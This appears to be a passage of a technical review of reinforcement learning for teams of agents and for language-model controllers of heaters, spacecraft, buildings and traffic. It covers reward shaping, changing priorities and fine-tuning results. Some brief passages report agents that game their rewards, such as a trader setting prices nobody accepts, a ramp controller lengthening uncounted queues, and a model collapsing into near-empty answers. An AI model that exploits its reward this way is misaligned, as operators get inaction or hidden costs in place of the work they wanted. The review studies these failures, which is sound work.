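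The experiments with larger tasks allow a direct comparison. In every row below, both the single model and the ordinary team were trained with GRPO or a close variant.

| Task and study | Single model | Team, ordinary training | Team, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, separate weights (Feng and colleagues) | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| Search, shared weights (Feng and colleagues) | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
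| Mathematics, shared weights (Feng and colleagues) | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, shared weights (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Programming, separate weights (Zhao and colleagues) | 12.1% | 10.3% | 18.1% |

The team scored lower than the single model in four of the five rows with ordinary training. With improved training, it scored higher in all five, but by less than 2 percentage points in the search task. A developer who simply applies GRPO to a team may therefore get a system that is more complicated and less accurate than one model.

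Some of the teams' lead may not come from teamwork. A team usually generates more text per question, and extra computation tends to help a single model too. When Zhao and colleagues let a single model revise its own programs and mathematical answers over several turns, its results did not improve. But in their mathematics, planning and puzzle tasks, the team included an agent that could run code, while the single model worked without one. The lead on route planning, 96% against 11% for the smaller model, may come more from the code than from having two agents. The code also explains how a team could do so well on a task whose parts depend on each other, where Su and Wu's formulas would favour a single model.

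Lower cost can be a better reason to use a team than higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues started with a team of 7-billion-parameter models, then replaced the search and answer agents with 3-billion-parameter models and kept the larger model as the verifier. Accuracy stayed almost the same, while the cost of running the team fell by 42% and the time per question by 32%.

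## Can a working team be retuned when priorities change?

An operator's priorities may change after a team has learned its task. A mobile network that mainly had to save energy may have to keep delays low during a festival. Training a new team could take days, so the operator would rather change the reward and keep training the existing one.

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how changes in priorities affect a team of three small neural networks. An operator writes an instruction, such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage", and an LLM turns it into reward weights. The LLM sets the agents' reward but doesn't control them, and training leaves it unchanged. All three agents receive the same reward, so the competition is between goals within that reward.

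### A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

In the main task, the agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks without colliding. The LLM, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, gives a weight between 0 and 5 to each of five features of the current state:

- how close each agent is to its nearest landmark;
- how well the team covers all the landmarks;
- how well the agents avoid crowding each other;
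- how widely they spread out;
- how fast they move.

The weighted sum of these features is the state's potential, Φ. At each step, the team receives the task's ordinary reward plus

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It rewards the agents for progress straight away and takes the reward back if they lose that progress.

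Suppose γ is 0.9 and a two-step task starts in a state with a potential of 2 and ends in one with a potential of 0. One route passes through a state with a potential of 5, and the other through a state with a potential of 1.

| Middle state | F on step 1 | F on step 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2 |
| Potential 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −2 |

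Both totals equal the negative of the starting potential, because the middle state's potential is added once and subtracted once. The shaping therefore gives neither route an advantage, and the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard methods, fixed shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience can then correct.

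The result also holds when agents have conflicting rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that giving each agent its own potential does not change the game's Nash equilibria, and that no other form of shaping guarantees this for every game. But shaping may change which equilibrium the agents reach.

Under this guarantee, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so an operator can't make the ideal team avoid more collisions by raising the weight on avoiding them. The higher weight can only help or hinder the agents as they learn the original task. The exception is a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode, because the agents' final positions then affect the total reward.

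### When the weights change

Now suppose the operator doubles every weight while the agents are in the middle state. That state's potential rises from 5 to 10 on the first route and from 1 to 2 on the second. The first route's total becomes 2.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −6.5, and the second's becomes −1.1 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.9, so shaping now favours the second route for reasons unrelated to the task. The change leaves a residue of γ times the middle state's old potential minus its new one, which is −4.5 on the first route and −0.9 on the second. Keddouri and colleagues list such residues among the ways changing weights can harm a team.

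But the residue can be avoided. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that the guarantee still holds if the designer scores each state once, when the agent arrives, and reuses that score when the agent leaves. In the example, both totals then return to −2 no matter how often the weights change.

In one test, an agent in a maze received a new random shaping potential between 0 and 50 for every state it entered. The agent took longer to learn but still found the shortest route, 41 steps. In a second test, two agents had to choose the same action to earn the highest reward, and they were penalized for a mismatch. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned it more often, because the shaping altered their exploration. The agents always settled on an equilibrium of the original game.

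So agents can learn even when the reward never stops changing. And in Keddouri and colleagues' experiments, the weights changed only between episodes. The potentials within each episode therefore still cancelled, and the residue can't explain much of what happened.

### Outdated rewards in stored experience

The agents learned with QMIX, a standard method for teams that share one reward. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and another network, the mixer, combines these estimates into a value for the whole team. QMIX trains repeatedly on stored experience, and here it drew 32 episodes at a time from the latest 5,000.

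Each stored step keeps the reward the team received at the time. If the operator changes the weights, then 1,000 episodes later 80% of the stored episodes still have rewards based on the old weights, or about 26 of the 32 episodes in a typical draw. Keddouri and colleagues argue that training then averages over inconsistent objectives. This differs from the problem of changing partners, because the rewards would be out of date even if all the other agents kept their policies fixed.

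Learning rewards from human feedback raises the same problem. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a simple remedy, recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This made training more stable and considerably improved performance.

Recalculating the potential would take little computation for the landmark team. The potential is a weighted sum of five features, so it would be enough to store those five numbers for each state and multiply them by the current weights. Keddouri and colleagues did not include this among their remedies.

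Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the new weights must apply to both potentials in F. Updating only Φ(next state) would bring back a residue. Even after correct recalculation, the agents still have value estimates from the old reward, which they must relearn after each change. The designer could instead empty the store at each change, but this would discard useful experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

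Another approach is to select stored experience more carefully. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the selection as the environment changes. On four simulated robot tasks, the method improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing ways of reusing experience.

Methods that train only on fresh attempts don't store outdated rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an argument that policy-gradient methods suit changing rewards better than value-based methods, which include QMIX. PPO and GRPO normally train on recent attempts, so a team of LLMs trained with them should largely avoid the problem of outdated rewards, although it would still have to adapt to the new reward.

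### What the experiments found

Keddouri and colleagues compared four ways of training on three tasks, with five runs of 100,000 episodes for each combination. The first used no shaping. The second asked the LLM for new weights before every episode, while the operator's instruction also changed from time to time. The third froze the weights within long phases of training. The fourth smoothed every revision:

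w_new = 0.2 × LLM's weights + 0.8 × w_old

In the foraging task, agents can collect food only if enough of them load it at the same moment. The battle task, based on the game *StarCraft II*, pits three soldiers against three opponents. The average success rates were:

| Training | Landmarks | Foraging | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
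| Weights frozen in phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Constant revision ruined the landmark team's performance in all five runs, none of which exceeded 18%. It did no visible harm in the foraging task. Without shaping, the foraging agents almost never discovered that they had to load food together, so even shaping that kept changing was valuable. The battle team was already close to perfect.

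Keddouri and colleagues infer that the risk depends on how well a team does without shaping. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis because they had only one task of each kind, and the tasks also differ in length, reward and type of cooperation.

The comparison also lacks a team whose weights stayed fixed. Shaping raised the result from 74.4% to 86.7%, but fixed weights set by hand might have done as well. Bahrpeyma recommends that studies of changing rewards include a version with the changes switched off, which would have answered this question.

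### Did outdated rewards cause the collapse?

A reduction in outdated rewards can't easily explain why smoothing worked. After a new instruction, the smoothed weights cover 89% of the distance to their new values within 10 episodes and about 99% within 20. The store takes 5,000 episodes to turn over, so the smoothed team trained on nearly as many rewards from old instructions as the unsmoothed one. For the weights to change as slowly as the store does, the smoothing factor would have to be about 0.001 instead of 0.2.

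Smoothing does reduce random variation in the LLM's answers to the same instruction. If these variations are independent, a smoothing factor of 0.2 cuts their standard deviation to a third. That may be why smoothing helped, but Keddouri and colleagues did not separate this variation from the deliberate changes of instruction.

Random variation should also do less harm than a consistent error. If every kind of experience in the store has the same mix of weights, the average shaping reward is the one that the average weights would give. This is still potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The shaping was also small, at about 5% of the ordinary reward.

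A further experiment points to the learning method. Keddouri and colleagues replaced QMIX's mixer with a simple sum of the agents' estimates, a method called VDN, and left the rest of the training unchanged. On the landmark task, the team with constantly revised weights reached 75.2%, compared with 80.0% without shaping. The standard deviation between runs was about 11 points in both cases, so the difference could be chance. VDN also trains on stored experience, so outdated rewards alone can't explain the collapse to 15.2% under QMIX.

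The choice of smoothing factor raises similar doubts. Each row below comes from a single run on the landmark task:

| Smoothing factor | Best success rate | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Slower changes weren't always safer in these runs, since 0.1 did far worse than the faster settings of 0.2 and 0.5. The result for 0.2 is reliable, because the five full runs at that setting all ended between 84% and 91%. The results in the other rows may reflect luck as much as smoothing, and 0.2 may not be right for another team.

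### Fine-tuning a finished team

Keddouri and colleagues also tried to redirect a landmark team that had finished training. They first gave it ten different instructions without training it further. Every time, the team succeeded in 85% of episodes and had a collision rate of 0.22, because the agents never receive the instruction. The instruction affects only their reward, which makes no difference once learning has stopped.

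They then resumed training for 5,000 episodes under each of three instructions, this time with fixed weights.

| Instruction | Weight on nearest landmark | Weight on team coverage | Weight on avoiding collisions | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush to landmark | 5 | 0 | 1 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| Team coordination | 1 | 5 | 2 | 80.0% | 0.0% |

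Keddouri and colleagues conclude that a late change of reward destabilises a team just as constant changes during training do. But they report no control in which the same team resumed training with its old reward weights, so the restart itself could have caused the instability. The restart raised the share of random actions back to 10% before lowering it to 1%. If it also began with an empty store of episodes, the agents would at first have learned from a small and one-sided set.

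The results fit that explanation rather well. The coordination instruction put the most weight on the original task, covering all the landmarks, and success still fell to zero. If the new priorities had caused the damage, this instruction should have caused less than the others. All three tests started from the same trained team, so they can't show how often such a collapse would happen.

Success here means the agents cover all three landmarks, which is not always the right measure for a new instruction. An operator who asks the team to avoid collisions would want to know the collision rate, which the results after fine-tuning don't include. A team that covered two landmarks and never collided might have done what the operator wanted. The measure also fits poorly with "rush to landmark", which rewards each agent for approaching the nearest landmark even if a partner is already there.

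Even so, the original score can't be dismissed. Fixed potential-based shaping should leave the best policy unchanged, so a team that learned well would still cover the landmarks under all three instructions. The drop to almost zero is a real training failure, but its cause is unknown. This is too little evidence to support Keddouri and colleagues' recommendation that operators rely on explanations and human override instead of retraining.

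### The policy cliff

Reward changes can have abrupt effects even when training works perfectly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best policy depends on the reward. A small change in the reward changes the value of each action only slightly, but if two actions are almost equally good, that may be enough to reverse their order and switch the best policy completely.

For example, in the network from the earlier sections, a single agent runs the servers at normal speed and minimises the delay in milliseconds plus w times the power in kilowatts. It only has to decide whether to leave the lightly loaded cell on, with a delay of 20 ms and power of 10 kW, or switch it off, with a delay of 30 ms and power of 7 kW.

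| Weight on power, w | Cost with cell on | Cost with cell off | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 53.0 | 53.1 | Leave it on |
| 3.4 | 54.0 | 53.8 | Switch it off |

Raising the weight by 3% abruptly adds 10 ms to the delay. An operator who expected a small adjustment might mistake this for a malfunction, but the agent is doing what the new weight requires.

Xu proves that changing a task's rewards can alter an action's value by at most the largest change in any single reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, changes of up to 0.01 per step can alter a value by at most 1, so an action that leads every alternative by more than 2 stays the best. When several actions tie, however, even the smallest change can matter. If an agent chooses evenly among ten tied actions and one becomes slightly better, the agent will shift the 90% of its probability that was on the other nine to that action.

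Ties are common in language, where many answers may be equally correct. If the reward covers only correctness, a short answer and a long one score the same, and a tiny penalty for length makes the short one score higher. Developers can break ties this way deliberately, but Xu argues that the same effect can also cause unexpected changes in style or safety when they revise a reward model.

The policy cliff alone does not explain why the landmark team collapsed. An agent that switches between nearly tied actions loses almost none of the reward it is trained on. In the network, leaving the cell on at a weight of 3.4 would score only 0.2 worse. A switch causes a large drop in success only if the reward omits much of what success requires, or if the agent's value estimates are wrong. Wrong estimates are a possible cause here. In a landmark team trained with smoothed weights, the agents' action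 values differed by only 0.027 on average, so small errors could have changed many choices.

A standard way to make this abrupt change more gradual is entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. In the network example, suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−cost). Raising w from 3.3 to 3.4 then lowers the probability of leaving the cell on from 52% to 45%, instead of from 100% to zero. However, the agent often picks the slightly worse action, and a network operator may not want a cell that switches on and off at random.

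### Freezing, smoothing or asking in advance

Freezing the weights in phases and smoothing them did about equally well on the landmark task, and the difference of 2.6 points was not statistically significant. Freezing gives the operator a chance to test the team before each change. It also suits priorities that change rarely, provided the designer recalculates or discards the old rewards at the start of each phase. Smoothing is more useful when the weights are noisy, as an LLM's answers may be. For a single deliberate change, smoothing with a factor of 0.2 is practically the same as switching at once.

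Both methods still require the team to learn again whenever the operator changes priorities. The alternative is to train for many priorities beforehand and give the agent the current ones as an input. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) did this for a single agent in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network receives the priorities as numerical weights, along with the state, and estimates each action's value for each objective separately. The agent multiplies these estimates by the weights and picks the action with the highest total.

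Stored rewards remain usable when priorities change, because the agent stores one number per objective and applies the weights only when it learns. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes using each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with past weights. The current weights help the agent adapt quickly, and the past ones keep it from forgetting what it learned before.

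Abels and colleagues tested this in a simulated mine, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The best policy is one of seven types, depending on the prices. When fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing, so an agent that stays at its base isn't necessarily too cautious.

After a long spell of expensive fuel, the agent's recent experience contains little mining, which leaves it badly prepared for cheaper fuel. Abels and colleagues therefore keep a second store of complete episodes whose results differ as widely as possible. The second store improved every method they tested. Only the network that takes the weights as an input both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes and reached the best policies when the weights changed regularly.

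These weights apply to the objectives themselves, so unlike potential-based shaping, they can change which policy is best. That makes this approach the closest match to what an operator means by new priorities. However, the designer has to know the objectives in advance, the agent has to be trained on the range of weights it will meet, and choosing good weights is as hard as before.

The evidence from the mine also concerns one agent. In a team, every member would need the new weights at the same time, or some would still be pursuing the old balance. Supplying an input also doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. Jin and colleagues specified a low budget in their LLM coordinator's prompt, and the team still overspent.

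## How well do language models work as controllers, and does fine-tuning help?

An operator can give an LLM-based controller new priorities by rewriting its prompt, without further training. But this only helps if the model can run the equipment competently. Researchers have tested this ability on heaters, spacecraft, traffic and buildings, mostly with one controller that must balance several objectives.

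### One control cycle

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models regulate the temperature in a box with a heater and a fan. The box had the same dimensions as the greenhouse in Rasheed and colleagues' experiments. One cycle takes a minute:

1. Software writes the current temperature, the outside temperature and the target into a message.
2. The model replies with a heater setting between 0 and 1, a fan setting of 0 or 1, and a short reason.
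3. A program checks the reply and asks for a new one if it is invalid.
4. The heater and fan keep these settings for 60 seconds while the temperature changes.
5. Software takes the next reading and writes the next message.

Only the two settings affect the box. The reason is for people to read and may not reflect how the model arrived at the settings.

### Why control is harder to learn than question answering

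A program can check the answer to a mathematics question immediately, but judging a heater setting requires waiting to see how the temperature changes over the following minutes. If warm air takes three minutes to reach the sensor, a controller that checks the temperature once a minute and turns the heater up after every low reading will do so three times before it sees any effect.

A controller must also choose exact numerical settings from many possible combinations. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) simulates an air-conditioning system for four office zones. Every five minutes, the controller sets four zone dampers, an outdoor-air damper, a cooling valve and a fan. Even with only ten possible values for each device, there would be 10 million combinations. The controller's readings also omit some things that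 matter, such as wall temperature, so two identical sets of readings may require different settings.

A controller's mistakes also affect its later decisions, whereas a wrong answer to one mathematics question doesn't affect the next. A controller that lets a room overheat has to make its next decision with the room already hot. If its training examples came from a well-run building, they may not include any hot rooms.

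### Balancing two goals from a prompt

Østensen and colleagues first asked the models only to follow a target temperature that changed over about six hours. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 missed the target by an average of 0.086 °C. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral stayed within 1 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, left the fan on and the heater low even when the box was several degrees too cold.

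The researchers then changed the prompt to put minimal heater use first and accuracy second. Qwen-3 used less heat, and its error rose only slightly, to 0.098 °C. GPT-4o also stayed within 0.2 °C. Mistral almost stopped heating, and its error rose to 6.536 °C, the worst of the five.

A literal reading of the prompt partly explains Mistral's behaviour. If minimal use of the heater comes first, the best choice is never to turn it on. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o found a compromise that the operator presumably wanted but hadn't described. But Mistral also tried to warm the box with the fan, which was a mistake.

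When the prompt restricted the fan instead, Qwen-3's error was 0.104 °C. GPT-4o cut its fan use further and became much less accurate, because it had trouble cooling the box after each peak. Mistral hardly used the fan and left the heater at a nearly constant setting, so the temperature kept rising. Phi-4 Mini became more accurate, but apparently only because it had one fewer device to control.

These models are small or old by today's standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. But the results show that the same instruction about priorities can affect different models very differently, so an engineer who replaces the model has to retest the prompt.

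### Past examples and prediction tools

Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a controller with only its prompt, with a database of earlier runs, and with tools that predicted the effect of proposed settings. All versions could follow the target. The versions with the database or with one of the neural-network predictors were the most accurate, while the other predictors gave middling results.

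When the prompt was changed to make lower fan use the first priority, accuracy fell mainly in the versions with predictors. The prompt-only and database versions hardly changed, because they already used the fan sparingly. The versions with predictors were better at reducing fan use, so they lost more accuracy, which was now the second priority.

Østensen and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Their tool simulated the next ten minutes under each plan the model proposed. With it, Qwen-3 kept the temperature steadier and used both the heater and the fan less.

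But a model can misread a good prediction. In one of Rasheed and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had to warm the greenhouse from 27 to 30 °C. The predictor gave 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat. GPT-4o chose 80%, saying it was closest to the target and that full heat might overshoot. In another example, a database search stopped before it found any measurements. GPT-4o still cited "historical data" and turned on the fan, although the greenhouse was 2.6 °C too cold. Software can prevent the second kind of error by blocking any action until the search returns at least one record.

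### Fine-tuning on good examples

If engineers can calculate good actions, they can train a model to copy them. Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues did this with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025). In the simplest task, a 13-billion-parameter model had to bring an unstable spring to rest. The table shows how far the model's cost, which combines distance from rest and control effort, exceeded the optimum.

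| Example trajectories in training | Ordinary starting points | Much more distant starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,117% | 1,598% |
| 3 | 59% | 498% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% |

A harder task was to move a spacecraft to a higher, circular orbit within one revolution. The model received the spacecraft's position and velocity and output a three-component thrust vector, in numbers of up to seven digits. Half of the 1,600 training trajectories began at disturbed points along the route, so the model also learned to recover after drifting off course.

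The fine-tuned models reached the target in all 100 tests. When the researchers shifted the starting points away from those in training, the 7-billion-parameter model failed once. The optimiser that had produced the training examples failed 17 times, although it was far more accurate when it succeeded. The optimiser began every search from the same crude guess, so a better first guess might have reduced its failures. Still, the model had learned only from the optimiser's successes, yet it reached the target in cases where the optimiser failed.

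Landing was harder. The fuel-saving solution switches the engine between its lowest and highest thrust, so small errors can destabilise the descent. The models usually kept to the thrust limits but broke them more often near the end, where they had fewer examples of disturbed flight. Zucchelli and colleagues also compared a model trained only for landing with one trained for both landing and orbit transfer. The landing-only model's best landings were more accurate, but on average the two did about equally well. Training on both tasks changed accuracy and cost on orbit transfer by only about 2%.

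### Fine-tuning on consequences

To train a controller with reinforcement learning, engineers need a score for each action that accounts for its later effects. In *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026), a model decides each hour how hard to run a heat pump that fills a cold-water tank. Filling the tank when electricity is clean and drawing on it later reduces carbon emissions.

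There are only four settings: off, one third, two thirds and full. The researchers could therefore calculate the exact long-term value Q of every setting by working backwards from the end of the period. They turned these values into rewards with

reward of setting a = e^(Q(a)/0.05) / sum of e^(Q/0.05) over all four settings

If the four settings lead to 0, 0.05, 0.20 and 1.00 kg more emissions than the best choice, their rewards are about 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 and 0. A nearly optimal setting therefore still earns some credit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b trained on 30 such decisions with a variant of GRPO. The results for a three-day test were:

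| Controller | Emissions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 95.4 kg |
| No storage tank | 85.9 kg |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt only | 70.5 kg |
| Small neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 67.5 kg |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 61.2 kg |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 60.9 kg |
| Best possible | 60.8 kg |

Fine-tuning removed about 96% of the smaller model's excess emissions, mainly by making good answers more frequent. The model could already produce such answers before fine-tuning. When the researchers sampled ten answers for each decision and picked the optimal action whenever it appeared, the model produced the same schedule before and after fine-tuning.

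The same approach failed on the four-zone air system. One training run of 200 steps brought no lasting improvement in the proposed settings and none in actual operation. The model could not reliably predict how a setting would change the temperature or the carbon dioxide level, before or after training. GRPO can only reinforce actions that the model already tries, and a model that can't predict the effects of its settings may rarely try a good combination of all seven. A single run can't rule out that a different training configuration would have worked.

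It was also hard to score the proposed actions accurately. The researchers considered using a critic to predict each action's future reward. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated results, but it picked the best proposed action in only 7 of 30 situations. The high correlation came from differences between situations, such as the time of day, while GRPO compares actions within one situation. The researchers therefore simulated the rest of the day for every proposed action.

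The choice of score therefore matters for traffic signals too. *DGLight* (2026) uses GRPO to train an LLM to choose which directions get a green light, and a critic scores the choices. A critic may rank a junction's few options more reliably than combinations of seven continuous settings, but a high overall correlation would not prove that it does. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) first trains a Llama model to imitate GPT-4o mini's decisions at simulated junctions, keeping only those followed by enough reward over the next several steps. The Llama model then trains on the simulator's rewards. *ProcessLight* (2026) adds rewards for individual reasoning steps, since a model can misjudge the traffic and still choose the right signal by chance.

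The air system also shows that a prompted controller can shift the balance between objectives. GPT-5 used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than a standard set of control rules, but it brought in less fresh air and kept carbon dioxide within its limit less often. A small network trained for this building saved 4.5% and improved both temperature and air quality, so GPT-5's larger saving was not clearly the better result.

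### Training on the after-effects of actions

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, built the delay into GRPO itself. One of their tasks was to manage eight entrance ramps on an expressway in the Chinese city of Changchun. Every three minutes, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters chooses how readily each ramp should close when traffic builds up. For each training situation:

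1. The model proposes eight decisions for the same traffic.
2. A simulator applies each decision for three minutes.
3. A frozen copy of the model then makes the decisions for the next nine minutes.
4. GRPO compares the total number of vehicles that left the road in each of the eight simulations.

Suppose keeping a ramp open lets 30 more vehicles through in the first three-minute interval but causes a jam that holds back 15 in each of the next three. The decision gains 30 vehicles if only the first interval is scored, but has a net loss of 15 over all four.

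The second task was to run a group of solar panels, batteries, car chargers and air conditioners at the lowest cost. He and colleagues trained the models in simple simulators and tested them in more detailed ones. The table shows the change from a conventional controller:

| Controller | Vehicles through | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that controls the equipment directly | +0.6% | +10.7% |
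| Small network that sets modes | +3.5% | −1.9% |
| Qwen3, prompt only | −2.1% | +7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | +0.1% | +3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | +0.4% | +2.8% |
| Qwen3, GRPO scored on the first interval | +4.7% | −1.7% |
| Qwen3, GRPO scored on four intervals | +6.6% | −4.4% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for more than three quarters of Qwen3's improvement over prompting, and the longer evaluation accounts for the rest. Longer simulations use more computing power, so He and colleagues tried spending the same amount of computing power on additional short simulations. These gave only about a quarter of the longer evaluation's extra benefit on traffic and a third on energy. Doubling the evaluation length to eight intervals added very little.

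The conventional ramp controller reacts only to current traffic, while the LLM also receives a forecast, which accounts for part of the 6.6% difference. The small network that sets modes is a fairer comparison because it had the same information and choices as the LLM. Compared with that network, the fine-tuned LLM let 3.1% more vehicles through and cut energy costs by 2.5%.

It also didn't sacrifice one objective for another. The energy reward combined electricity, use above the contracted limit, uncharged cars and uncomfortable rooms into a single penalty, and all four parts fell. Most of the reduction came from charging more cars and exceeding the limit less. By contrast, the small network that controlled the ramps directly raised traffic slightly, but its ramp queues were 52% longer than the conventional controller's. Its reward counted vehicles that left the road but not those waiting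 to enter.

### Do fine-tuned controllers learn to do nothing?

An LLM-based controller could in principle collapse into caution as other agents do. But it is hard to find published cases of fine-tuned LLM controllers that learned to hold their settings, defer every decision or never act. It is also hard to find experiments that train a team of LLM controllers on conflicting rewards in a technical system. The expectation that such teams would become passive is therefore largely inferred from how other agents behave.

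Some of the evidence comes from small networks, such as the one controlling the simulated hand that stopped moving under a strict limit on dropped pens. Similarly, in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), a small trading agent's reward stayed flat for long periods, probably because it set prices at which nobody would trade. That avoided losses but also gave up profits.

The closest case for an LLM comes from programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair faults in whole software projects. Nearly every attempt failed, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Within 30 steps, the model's choices lost nearly all their randomness and its answers shrank to about four tokens, while the training job kept running normally. The model stopped doing useful work because the task was too hard, but its training involved no safety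 penalty or competing agent.

Prompted models can become passive without further training. In *LiveOption* (2026), one model made no trade in 95.8% of sessions after the researchers removed the figures that describe an option's risk, though declining to trade without those figures may be sensible. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) describes the opposite problem in other LLM traders, which buy and then immediately sell again. An LLM that sets controls directly may therefore be as likely to change them too often as too rarely.

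Training can also make agents take more turns or fewer, depending on the tasks and rewards. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) applied the same method to two sets of tasks with different rewards. Agents took 32% more turns after one run and 11% fewer after the other.

A controller could also learn to do nothing if training ignores the delayed benefits of acting. Suppose more ventilation lowers the reward by 0.2 now but prevents a penalty of 1 for stale air ten minutes later. If training scores only the first five minutes, doing nothing earns 0 and ventilating earns −0.2, so GRPO would favour doing nothing. Over four five-minute intervals, doing nothing earns −1 and ventilating still earns −0.2. This is a calculation from the reward, and nobody appears to have shown that the problem has made an LLM controller passive.

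Such problems may persist even as the reward rises. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found agents whose reward improved while their choice of questions did not, and sometimes got worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose reasoning looked varied but followed much the same template whatever the input. An engineer can test for this by changing the readings and checking whether the settings change too. The engineer can also count how often the controller leaves every setting unchanged, before and after training, to see whether it has become less active.

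The closest experiments on conflicting rewards again involve markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained small LLM traders with GRPO, either against a scripted rival or against copies of themselves. The copies compete for profit but share one set of weights, unlike two separately trained controllers with opposing goals for the same plant. GRPO's instability in cooperative teams makes trouble plausible for such controllers, but it doesn't show what form that would take.

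### Acting directly or setting targets

An LLM can set each device directly, as in the heater and spacecraft experiments, or it can choose targets and leave the exact settings to a conventional controller. The ramp model from He and colleagues takes the second approach. It picks one of four modes for each ramp, and a simple rule opens or closes the ramp every minute according to the traffic.

The practical case for targets is strong. A conventional controller can react quickly and respect physical limits every time, while the LLM has minutes to answer. If the LLM's reply is invalid, the ramps simply keep their previous modes for another three minutes. Setting targets also leaves fewer options to learn:

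| System | Options per decision | Effect of reinforcement fine-tuning on the same LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-water tank | 4 | 13% lower emissions |
| Solar panels, batteries, chargers and air conditioners | 81 | 11% lower cost |
| Expressway ramps | 65,536 | 9% more vehicles |
| Four-zone air system, direct control | at least 10 million | no improvement |

The number of options is probably only part of the explanation, because these systems also differ in how predictable they are. Zucchelli and colleagues' models learned to produce exact thrust vectors, but they learned from examples that contained the right numbers. Precise control seems much harder to learn when the model has to find those numbers by trial and error.

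Targets may also make a policy less dependent on the simulator it trained in. When He and colleagues moved their small networks to the more detailed traffic simulator, throughput fell by 10.1% for the network that controlled the ramps directly and by 5.3% for the one that set modes. The direct network had performed best in the simple simulator. These networks were not LLMs, however, and no experiment here compares the same LLM in both roles.

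The approach has also worked in real buildings, though with a different kind of learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in which a reinforcement-learning program adjusted the targets of existing cooling controllers at two sites. The program cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other while keeping conditions about as comfortable as before.

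An LLM can also stay outside the control loop. In *Never too Prim to Swim*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to tune a simulated underwater vehicle between training rounds. The LLMs read records of the vehicle's performance and adjusted the weights on goals such as accuracy and energy use, as well as two settings of a conventional controller. A small network chose the vehicle's pitch, turning rate and propeller speed, and the conventional controller turned these into control signals. The LLMs' response time doesn't matter in this setup, but they can't help with a situation that arises during a dive.

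Direct control makes most sense where no trusted controller exists, or where the available targets would rule out the best solution. For example, a model that can only choose among four ramp modes can't use a better one outside that set. Direct control also suits tasks in which all the devices have to move together, provided the model understands their effects and can answer fast enough for real equipment, which can't be paused like a simulator.

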